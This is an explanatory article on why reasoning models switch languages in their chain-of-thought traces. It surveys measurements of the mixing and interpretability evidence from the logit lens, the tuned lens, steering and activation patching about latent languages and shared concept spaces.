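# What Language Mixing in Model Reasoning Reveals About Internal Computation

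## Reasoning traces and the forms language mixing takes

Language mixing is the use of more than one natural language in the text an AI model writes while it works on a problem. It occurs in reasoning models, which are large language models trained to write out long working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Most traces stay in the language of the question, but researchers have begun to treat the exceptions as evidence about the computation inside the model.

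In one short example, a model is asked in English how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The trace starts in English, with the calculation that the least common multiple is 60. The next step, counting the multiples of 60 up to 100, is in Chinese, as is the remark that 60 × 2 = 120 is too big. The trace then returns to English for the conclusion that only 60 qualifies, so the answer is one. Nothing in the question called for Chinese, and no step of the argument is missing at either switch.

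Language mixing is distinct from two related terms. Linguists use "code-switching" for people alternating between languages, and some papers apply the term to models. "Language confusion" means output in a language the user did not ask for, whether or not the model writes a reasoning trace. Language mixing also includes traces written entirely in a language other than the prompt's.

### How a model writes a trace

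A language model processes text in chunks called tokens. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Because a hidden state consists of numbers rather than words, researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it is closer to one language than to others.

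After the last layer, an output step turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the person running the model sets. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the English "Next" with a logit of 2 and the Chinese 接下来 ("next") with a logit of 1. At T = 1, the English token has a probability of 73% and the Chinese one 27%. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 62% and 38%. At T = 0, called greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit.

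The model picks one token, adds it to the text, and then runs again with the longer text as its input, so a single token is enough to start a switch between languages. Once the model has written 接下来, the next prediction continues a text that ends in Chinese, and in the training data Chinese words mostly follow Chinese words. One unlikely draw can therefore lead to a whole paragraph of Chinese. Someone who sees only the paragraph can't tell whether Chinese had a high probability at the point of the switch or a low one and happened to be sampled.

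Training sets the probability a model gives each token. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text in many languages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example responses, each nearly always in one language because people have to read them. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that people prefer. Reasoning models usually also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Developers may leave the reasoning trace itself ungraded. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes rewarding the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, with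 no reward for staying in one language.

### How people noticed it

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. That November, the Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud published a reasoning model that anyone could download. Its description page, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, lists language mixing first among the model's limitations. In *QwQ*, the software blogger Willison (2024) describes asking the model in English to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and getting a long essay in Simplified Chinese, which began by restating the request. The model had just counted the r's in "strawberry" for him in English.

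Language mixing drew public attention in January 2025, when users noticed it in o1. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* and the technology site TechSpot collected posts from users who had seen the model's displayed reasoning switch into Chinese. TechSpot also mentions Persian. One user pointed out that none of the five or more messages in the conversation were in Chinese.

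People immediately offered guesses about the cause. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suspected the influence of Chinese firms that supply AI developers with expert-written training data. The engineer Rohan Paul proposed that some languages express certain problems in fewer tokens. Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, doubted that the model distinguishes languages, since everything it handles is text. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI gave probably the best reply, which was that nobody outside OpenAI could check any of these explanations.

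OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company hides o1's raw trace and shows users a model-generated summary. The Chinese characters in those screenshots may have come from the trace or entered when the model wrote the summary, so the o1 reports establish little more than that a switch occurred.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided better evidence of language mixing. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this model sometimes combined English and Chinese within a single trace, and links this mixing to the underlying model's training on both languages. Researchers can also download models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, read their full traces, and examine the hidden states behind them. Nearly all measurements of language mixing come from such models.

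### What the mixing looks like

The simplest form occurs when a model that reasons in English gets a question in another language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) studied the s1 models, multilingual Qwen models fine-tuned on just 1,000 English reasoning traces. Before fine-tuning, the models answered maths questions in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained eight worked examples in English. Afterwards, they reasoned almost entirely in English. On questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the s1 traces contained only English.

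Most of the rest followed a pattern that Yong and colleagues call quote-and-think. In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that amount of white, and the task is to find the total. In its trace, the model quotes the phrase 白色の繊維をその半分用いる, glosses it in English as half the amount of white fibre, and considers what その ("that") refers to. It then makes up a different Japanese phrase and notes that this wording would have changed the problem. So the model analyses the Japanese grammar while reasoning in English, rather than working only from a translation.

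The model seems to have learned this habit from its training data. Of the 1,000 English training traces, 68.3% quote phrases and then reason about them, and in at least half of those the phrases come from the question. A model that has learned to quote the question will produce Japanese whenever the question is in Japanese. When Yong and colleagues forced a trace into Japanese, the model quoted an English version of the question inside its Japanese reasoning. Mixing of this sort is weak evidence of which language the model prefers internally. Even among mixed-language sentences without quotation marks, at least 70% of those the team checked by hand used words from the prompt.

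Other switches have no such link to the prompt. For *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) read traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and sorted the switches into four patterns.

- **Short phrases, for precision or economy.** A Chinese sentence about dividing by zero ends in the English word "undefined". The Chinese candidates are vaguer, since 无意义 can also mean "meaningless" and 未定义 can suggest "not defined yet", and each costs two tokens where "undefined" costs one. The traffic also runs the other way, as in "the ratio of 相似 triangles", where the Chinese word means "similar".
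- **Technical terms.** Chinese sentences carry English names such as "Pythagorean identity" or "polynomial long division".
- **Stock formats.** "Wait a minute" opens a sentence that continues in Chinese, or a Chinese solution closes under the heading "Final Answer".
- **A full switch when stuck.** A Chinese trace reaches 或者 ("or perhaps"), continues with "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product", and stays in English. The model often fails to solve the problem anyway.

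The examples are real, but they don't establish the purposes that the labels assign to them. "For precision" is a reader's interpretation of why a word appeared. The trace that supplied "undefined" converts a point to polar coordinates in Chinese, and later follows the distance from the origin with the English aside "which is 3" and then a Chinese word for "correct". It is hard to see how that aside adds precision or saves words. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the stock formats may come from the fine-tuning examples. Finding out whether a switch served a purpose requires preventing it and seeing what happens to the answer.

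Language mixing depends heavily on the pair of languages involved. In a wider survey, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gathered about 7,000 traces from 15 models on prompts in 18 languages and classified each switch by function, form and coherence. Translating the prompt and quoting it were common functions, in line with quote-and-think. Form covers the size of a switch and the matrix language, which supplies most of the text. Most prompts led to traces with English as the matrix language, but prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to Chinese. Those three languages are unrelated to Chinese and to one another and use different scripts, so similarity between languages does not explain the use of Chinese.

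Coherence has two parts, and a text can do well on one but not the other. Fluency is how naturally the mixed text reads, and accuracy is whether its words mean what the context needs. Traces on Burmese prompts scored high on fluency and lower on accuracy, so they read smoothly but used wrong words. A language model assigned the scores, and its fluency ratings correlated only moderately (0.45) with an existing set of human-evaluated ratings, so the finding is tentative.

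Finally, some traces contain words that don't belong to any language. In an example from Li and colleagues, an English problem about imaginary money defines Trinkets, Blinkets and Drinkets. Midway through the trace, the model writes "Blinkey" instead of "Blinket", then returns to the correct form in the next paragraph. Near the end, it writes a single sentence in Chinese, saying that the result, 6 Trinkets, is consistent, and then finishes in English. The slip is minor, and "Blinket" was itself an invented word, but traces from OpenAI's later model o3 contain much stranger vocabulary.

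### Counting it

The simplest measure is the share of lines in each language. If half the lines of a trace are English, a fifth French and three tenths Chinese, the distribution is {en 0.5, fr 0.2, zh 0.3}. Entropy compresses such a distribution into one number by adding up −p log₂ p over the languages:

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 1.49 bits

An even three-way split would give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three languages, and a trace in one language gives 0. A trace wholly in Chinese scores 0 even if the prompt is in English, because entropy measures the mix of languages within the trace and doesn't depend on the language of the prompt.

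Li and colleagues use three other measures: the number of switches per problem, the average number of tokens between switches, and the fraction of tokens outside the prompt's language. They ran ten models on English and Chinese versions of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. These are the figures for four of the models on the Chinese version.

| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens between switches | Tokens outside the prompt's language |
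|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no RLVR) | 8.8% | 0.36 | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 217 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 688 | 0.38% |

Whether one model mixes languages more than another depends on the measure. Of the two DeepSeek models, R1 switches about twenty times as often, but R1-Zero writes more than twice as large a share of its tokens in the other language. R1 inserts isolated words, whereas R1-Zero seldom switches and stays in the other language longer when it does.

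How often the models switch also depends on the language of the question. On the English version of the same problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched on three of 500 problems (0.6%) and R1 on none. Nearly all of the measured switching was from Chinese questions into English. Switching from an English question into Chinese, which was reported in the news in January 2025, is rare in these models.

Linguists use separate indices to measure how much of a text is mixed and how often it switches languages. The Code-Mixing Index that Lin and Jurgens use is the share of words outside the dominant language, excluding items such as numbers that belong to no language. Their Integration Index is the number of language switches between adjacent words, divided by the number of possible switches. A text of four English and four Chinese words scores 0.5 on the Code-Mixing Index in any order. Its Integration Index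 is 1/7 if the words are grouped by language and 1 if the languages alternate word by word.

A different kind of entropy describes the model's options rather than the finished text. Li and colleagues take the probabilities that the token at a given position will be English or Chinese, rescale them to add up to 1, compute the entropy, and multiply it by the original sum. If English and Chinese each have a probability of 0.45, the score is 0.9 bits. If each has 0.05, with the rest going to symbols and digits, the score is 0.1. A high score means the trace could easily have continued in either language at that position, whether or not it switched there.

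All of the text measures depend on language-recognition software, which works poorly on reasoning traces, partly because mathematical notation is full of Latin letters in any language. Li and colleagues therefore strip out formulas, digits and Greek letters, and ignore function names such as "sin", single letters, and short runs of capitals that probably name a triangle. They then treat the remaining Latin letters as English and Han characters as Chinese. This works for their two languages, but applied more widely it would count French as English and the Han characters in Japanese as Chinese.

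Short text is also hard to classify by language. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, an early benchmark for responses in the wrong language, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) run their line-by-line detector only on lines of more than four words because it is less precise on shorter ones. Much of a mathematical trace consists of lines shorter than that. They found no good ready-made tool for single words, so they search for English dictionary words in languages with non-Latin scripts, and for characters from the wrong script in languages with Latin script. The second method would miss a Spanish word in a French response. Yong and colleagues left Latin-script languages out of their analysis of mixing altogether, after their detector mistook the German word "also" ("therefore") for English.

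Even good detectors may be too coarse to measure rare language mixing. The word-level detector that Lin and Jurgens use is right on 93.3% of held-out examples, but Li and colleagues find that only 0.38% of R1's tokens on Chinese prompts fall outside Chinese. An error rate of nearly 7% would hide mixing that rare. Heavy mixing is still easy to establish, but small differences between models that rarely mix are suspect.

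### Four explanations

One possibility is that the model's middle layers are biased towards one language whatever the prompt, and that this bias occasionally shows in the trace. The uneven figures for Chinese and English prompts fit a bias towards English. The Chinese-dominated traces on Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts fit less well, unless the bias itself changes with the prompt. If this explanation is right, the language favoured in the middle layers' hidden states before a switch should match the language the trace switches into, and altering the part of the hidden state that carries this bias should change which language that is.

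Li and colleagues favour a second explanation, that switching is a useful strategy that training has reinforced because it leads to right answers. *x1* (2026) provides some support by comparing a model trained to adapt its reasoning language with the model it started from. Responses that mixed more than before showed a larger net benefit than responses that mixed less, by 0.85% to 0.11% on a set of competition problems and by 0.26% to 0.21% on grade-school ones. This is a correlation, and the second gap is tiny. If the explanation is right, blocking a switch the model was about to make should reduce accuracy more than an equally intrusive constraint that leaves the language alone.

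Language mixing can arise from drift during training even if it has no benefit. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing keeps the trace in one language, and its wording can drift as long as the answers stay correct. Mixing should then increase during training even on problems where mixed traces do no better than single-language traces. Under the strategy explanation, this increase should not occur, because training would not reinforce a switch that earns no extra reward.

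The remaining explanation is sampling noise, which can account for at most some of the switches. When two tokens from different languages have similar probabilities, the model may sample the less likely one and continue from there. If this causes the switches, they should land in different places each time the model reruns the same problem, and they should become less frequent as the temperature drops. Marchisio and colleagues found that high temperatures make language confusion worse. But Li and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which involves no random sampling, and QwQ-32B-Preview still switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems, so noise can't explain those switches. It may explain others, since Li and colleagues found less mixing in R1-Zero than in R1, contrary to DeepSeek-AI's description of the two models, and suggest that greedy decoding may be the reason.

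## Which language the middle layers appear to use

If traces switch language because of a bias inside the model, researchers should be able to find that bias in the hidden states before the model writes a word. Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into a list of likely next tokens. In models trained mostly on English, the top token is often an English word even when the prompt and the answer are both in another language. This finding is solid for some models and tasks, but it is much less clear whether it means that the model reasons in English.

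### How the logit lens works

Hidden states in earlier layers have the same length as the one that leaves the last layer, so nothing stops a researcher from applying the output step to them too. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, did this with OpenAI's GPT-2 and described the results in a 2020 blog post. From layer to layer, the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. The formula is:

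p = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, and norm rescales it to a standard size, as the model does before its output step. U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying each number in a token's row by the matching number in the rescaled hidden state and adding up the results gives that token's logit.

A toy model with two numbers per hidden state and three tokens illustrates the method. Suppose the rows of U are (−1, 2) for "flower", (1, 2) for its Chinese equivalent 花, and (−1, −1) for "stone". The first number separates English from Chinese, and the second measures how close the meaning is to "flower".

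1. The hidden state in a middle layer is (−1, 7). Its root mean square is 5, so dividing by 5 gives (−0.2, 1.4).
2. The logit of "flower" is (−1 × −0.2) + (2 × 1.4) = 3.0. By the same sum, 花 gets 2.6 and "stone" gets −1.2.
3. Softmax turns these into 59% for "flower", 40% for 花 and 1% for "stone".

By the last layer, the hidden state is (5, 5), which rescales to (1, 1), and 花 now has a probability of 88%. A researcher would say that this model's latent language is English and its output language is Chinese. But the top token alone doesn't show that the middle hidden state was mostly about flowers and only slightly English.

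### Llama-2's detour through English

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to look for a latent language in Meta's Llama-2 models. English made up 89.7% of the models' training text. Chinese made up 0.13%, which was still 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens.

Many tokens don't belong to one language. "An", for instance, is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts with one obvious next word, and for Chinese they chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. They used three tasks:

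- **Translation.** The prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate.
- **Repetition.** The layout is the same, but both words in each pair are the same Chinese word, so the model only has to copy.
- **Cloze.** The model fills in the missing word in a Chinese sentence, for example one about something that people give as a gift and find in gardens.

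At each layer, the team compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent. Models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern on translation and cloze tasks. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, while the Chinese word's rose slowly, then jumped in the last five layers. These are the three phases for translation into Chinese in the largest model, which has 80 layers.

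| Layers | Entropy of the lens's predictions | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy can't exceed about 15 bits, so the lens shows almost nothing up to layer 40. Token energy measures how closely the hidden state's direction matches the directions of the rows of U, relative to how closely those rows match one another. When it is low, much of the hidden state doesn't affect the next token. For example, if the toy model's hidden states had a third number and every row of U had a zero in that position, that number could hold any information without changing which token scored highest.

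Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers operate in a "concept space", where a hidden state lies close to all the tokens that could express a concept. In their account, English tokens lie closest because the model saw so much English in training, so the concepts have an English bias. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English and works from there, because token energy is just as low while English leads as it was in the first half of the layers.

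The measurements are consistent with a concept space but don't establish one. Low token energy shows that the lens misses much of what the middle layers represent, but what it misses isn't necessarily neutral between languages. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they understand little about how the space is structured.

The English phase also appeared with German, French and Russian, and in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. The exception was the task of repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese word rose with that of the English one or before it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the English phase shrinks when a language's words have their own single tokens. All of the chosen Chinese words did, but only 13% of the Russian ones. Their test on Estonian counts against this explanation. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook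 English in the middle layers on the repetition task. Copying a word may require less processing of its meaning.

### Models trained on other mixtures

If the English bias comes from the training data, a model trained on a different mixture should have a different bias. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama-2's training text was 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Many of the 166 test words are split into several tokens, so the team multiplied the probabilities of the successive tokens to get the probability of each word.

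When the output was Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers appeared to use English, while Swallow's showed a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's showed almost no English on repetition and cloze tasks. For two languages outside its training mixture, LLM-jp favoured Japanese words before writing Chinese and English words before writing French. So a single model can have two latent languages, and which one appears depends on the output language.

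That supports the idea that traces expose a latent language, because a bias that varies with the output could produce the Chinese-dominated traces that Lin and Jurgens found on Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts. But Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model favours whichever latent language is more closely related to the output language, which can't explain why Chinese dominated the traces for those three. Their own data also contain an exception, since Swallow showed more Japanese when translating from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese. They suggest that French–Chinese word pairs in its training data may be responsible, but say this is hard to check.

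Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts in. The answer is April, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start, and the right answer appeared only in later layers. In Swallow, "nine" appeared in only one layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. They interpret this as a cultural bias that comes with the latent language. A single question can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that September is the most common answer to questions about school years in Llama-2's training data and the model takes some layers to use the word "Japan".

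### Content words and steering

All of these experiments test single words with one right answer, a task very different from writing a reasoning trace. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, 2025) had four larger models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they used the logit lens to check whether its English equivalent showed up in the hidden states.

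The results depended on the type of word. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le". Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions and determiners seldom did in Llama-3.1-70B or Aya-23-35B, a model designed for 23 languages.

In Mandarin, the share of words that went through English was 71% for Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B. Aya is the only one of the four that Schut and colleagues list as trained on Mandarin, so its low figure fits the pattern in the Japanese models. But training data can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral and Llama were both trained on plenty of French and German, and Mixtral still went through English more often than Llama in those languages.

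If language mixing exposes this bias, switches into English should fall mainly on content words. Some of the switches that Li and colleagues collected fit this prediction, such as "undefined", but others do not, such as "Wait a minute" and "which is 3". Another switch falls on a content word, 相似 ("similar"), but it is into Chinese rather than English.

The logit lens only reads hidden states, so Schut and colleagues also changed them, using a method called steering. To steer a model towards love, for example, a researcher subtracts the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" and adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes:

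hₗ ← hₗ + γ · (hₗ("love") − hₗ("hate"))

The number γ sets the strength. Schut and colleagues built such vectors for 72 target words, using example sentences in five languages, and added another vector to set the output language. They counted an attempt as successful when the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those built from sentences in the output language. The team argues that if concepts were stored the same way for every language, vectors from all five languages should have worked about equally well.

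This doesn't quite follow, because the models have read far more English than anything else, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. Vectors for the same concept in different languages pointed in fairly similar directions. The team also blended the hidden state for "capital of Canada" with the one for its Dutch translation. The blends produced correct answers about as often as the originals, and mainly the language of the answer changed. Models were most likely to answer in English. These results fit a shared space with an English bias, which is close to what Wendler and colleagues proposed.

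### What the logit lens can get wrong

The logit lens converts a hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary, so some token would rank highest even if the state represented a concept in no language at all. Tokens can also be ambiguous. Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese reasoning, could only distinguish English tokens from non-English ones. This ambiguity seriously limits research on models that switch into Chinese.

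English may also lead partly because the vectors the model stores for English tokens give them an advantage in the output step. In the toy model, a hidden state of (0, 7) favours neither language, so "flower" and 花 tie. Changing the row for "flower" from (−1, 2) to (−1, 2.5) makes it twice as probable as 花, although the hidden state is the same. English tokens have the same advantage in Wendler and colleagues' sketch of their concept space, where their vectors have a stronger concept component. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) found that several widely used models constantly give frequent tokens a high probability. In a model trained mostly on English, most of those tokens are English. Their study covers next-token prediction in general, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show how much of the English lead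 comes from the output step.

The lens can also mislead when different layers store the same information in different ways. Suppose an early layer of the toy model keeps its two numbers in the opposite order, so that (−1, 7) becomes (7, −1). The lens then gives 花 a probability of 85%, whereas with the usual order it gave "flower" 59%. Something similar happens in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the last token the model had read. The paper also compared how often, on average, the lens and the real output of GPT-Neo-2.7B favoured each token. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

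Their solution, the tuned lens, adjusts each hidden state before decoding it:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Each layer has its own matrix Aₗ, which can rotate or stretch the hidden state, and its own vector bₗ, which shifts it. The model stays fixed while training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ until the decoded prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In the toy example, training would make Aₗ swap the two numbers back. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

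The tuned lens is badly suited to finding a latent language because it is trained to match the model's final output. If a hidden state favours "flower" and the model goes on to write 花, training pushes the lens to output 花, which may hide English that is present in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues decided against using it for this reason. The logit lens, however, may show English that isn't there.

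Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied both lenses to the same hidden states, along with a third method that doesn't use the vocabulary. For this method, they fitted a probability distribution to each language's hidden states at each layer, then calculated which distribution a new hidden state most probably came from. Their study covered up to 12 models and 27 languages.

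On exam-style questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the tuned lens and the clouds favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clouds was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus-8B, the most multilingual model tested, both gave English little weight. In the two models with checkpoints saved during training, the clouds and the lens seldom favoured the same language at any checkpoint.

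Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no independent record of a model's internal language, so they can't tell which method is right. The clouds are also biased toward detecting traces of the input, because the team fitted them to text in each input language. Those traces could persist while the model does something else with the content.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than any single percentage. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation test, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2, a weaker one in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B. They used the same method each time, so the method doesn't automatically produce a strong result for English. The comparison is still imperfect because a more multilingual training mixture also changes which tokens are frequent.

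### English thought or a shared concept space

The dispute is partly about how neutral a "shared" space must be between languages. In 2025, *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* challenged the assumption that models think in English. It reports that as models advance, they develop a small core of parameters that belong to no particular language. But parameters that serve every language could still store concepts in a way that reflects the languages in the training data.

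*Double Trouble* (2026) provides evidence that learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. The study compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language. It aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell on 50 scales, such as red versus white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved the English concepts by more than the difference between two English-only training runs. So even if a model's languages share concepts, those concepts can still depend on which languages it was trained on.

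A more direct test is whether English and the content of the sentence appear together in the middle layers, as they should if a model composes its answer in English and then translates it. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested this with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They took sentences that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another, and copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time.

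In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, copying the internal state from a prompt that asked for English had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16, it turned most outputs into English. The effect was the same whether the state came from the same sentence, a different sentence, or an average over many sentences. Between layers 15 and 16, a score for overlap with the correct English translation rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the same sentence and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a different one. The same sentence gained an advantage only at layer 17.

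The layer for content was the same in a reading-comprehension test. Copying a state from a language in which the model answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying states from other questions left accuracy near 25%, the chance level for four options. Two other models showed the same order.

| Model | Layers | English signal | Content | Specific non-English language |
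|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The English signal at layer 16 resembles a general setting for the output language. It can't be an English draft of the sentence, because a state from any other sentence works equally well. Such a setting would explain why English tokens lead in the lens even if the model doesn't reason in English. The separation is less clear in Llama 3.1, where the signal builds up over several layers and the matching sentence already has a slight advantage.

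However, the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment shows when a request for English starts to affect the output. It doesn't prove that the model passes through English when the prompt asks for Khmer. Qian and Scherrer call English a default partly because their order of layers agrees with a separate logit-lens check, which has all the weaknesses of the lens. They also changed only the last position in the prompt, so the content may exist earlier at other positions. Other patching experiments, which belong with the question of how a model chooses its output language, test more directly whether languages share concepts.

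Nearly all of this evidence comes from single words, short translations and multiple-choice questions. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which tracks how shared concept spaces develop during training, warns that these spaces may behave differently in open-ended writing or reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did study reasoning models, in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, and found that the models' internal predictions develop in much the same way across languages, broadly in line with English.

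The best-supported view is that models trained mostly on English have shared representations with an English bias, which is strongest for content words and weaker in more multilingual models. The logit lens probably exaggerates this bias. The bias could help explain why most of the measured switches go from Chinese into English.

The middle layers' lean towards English does much less to explain when a switch happens. If the hidden states favour English at around half of all words, as they did when Llama-3.1-70B wrote Mandarin, a Chinese trace must pass through English-leaning states very often. Yet on Chinese problems QwQ-32B-Preview switched only once every couple of hundred tokens, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size from the same developer, switched far less often. Reasoning training may have changed the middle layers enough to explain that difference, but Bayazit and colleagues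 found that instruction tuning, a milder form of further training, barely changed the measured bias. The explanation more likely lies in the later layers, where the model settles on an output language.

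## How the output language is chosen, and what happens at a switch

A model represents the meaning of its next word partly separately from the word's language. Researchers can edit hidden states to change an answer from Chinese to Italian while keeping its meaning, or to change its meaning while keeping its language. A language switch in a reasoning trace therefore doesn't have to involve a change in the reasoning. It may come from a shift in the signals that set the output language, or from random sampling when two languages are almost equally likely.

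### Changing the language but not the meaning

The most direct evidence comes from activation patching, the method Qian and Scherrer used. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, then copy one of its hidden states into the same layer while the model processes a target prompt. If the answer changes, the copied state carried information that the later layers use.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied the method to Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. One source prompt contained five German words with their Italian translations, then the German word for "book". The target prompt contained five French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, for each of 200 pairs of prompts.

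| Layer of the copied state | Typical answer | Concept and language |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon, in Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon, in Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | book, in Italian |

Copying from layers 0 to 11 changed nothing. From layer 12, the copied state specified Italian as the output language but didn't yet contain the word to translate. The later layers still took that word from earlier in the prompt, where it was the French word for "lemon". From layer 17, the copied state also contained the concept of a book.

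Other work agrees only partly with this order. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, the signal for English also took effect just before the content, but the signal for a specific language other than English took effect well after it. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study in which Constanza Fierro and colleagues found that the concept came before the language on factual questions. The order seems to depend on the task and the model, but in all three studies language and content appear at different layers.

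A model could produce the pattern in the table even if it had no shared concepts. It might tie every concept to a language and learn a separate translation process for each pair of languages. Ten languages would then need ninety such processes, whereas a model with shared concepts would need only ten ways of putting a concept into words. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then over five input languages:

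average of (z_book + z_language) = z_book + average of z_language

The concept part survives averaging, and only the language part becomes a blend. If concept and language are inseparable, the model shouldn't be able to translate the average.

Dumas and colleagues took the hidden states for "book" from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, averaged them, and copied the result over the French word in the target prompt. Llama 2 translated the average into Chinese more reliably than a state from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the improvement came from combining languages. Five other models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same improvement. The concepts tested were all simple, and the team points out that it didn't test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being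 alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in other languages.

Whole sentences show a similar overlap. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. The hidden states of a sentence and its translation were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The same was true of BLOOM, a multilingual model in which the logit lens showed no dominant latent language, so a shared space doesn't have to be an English one.

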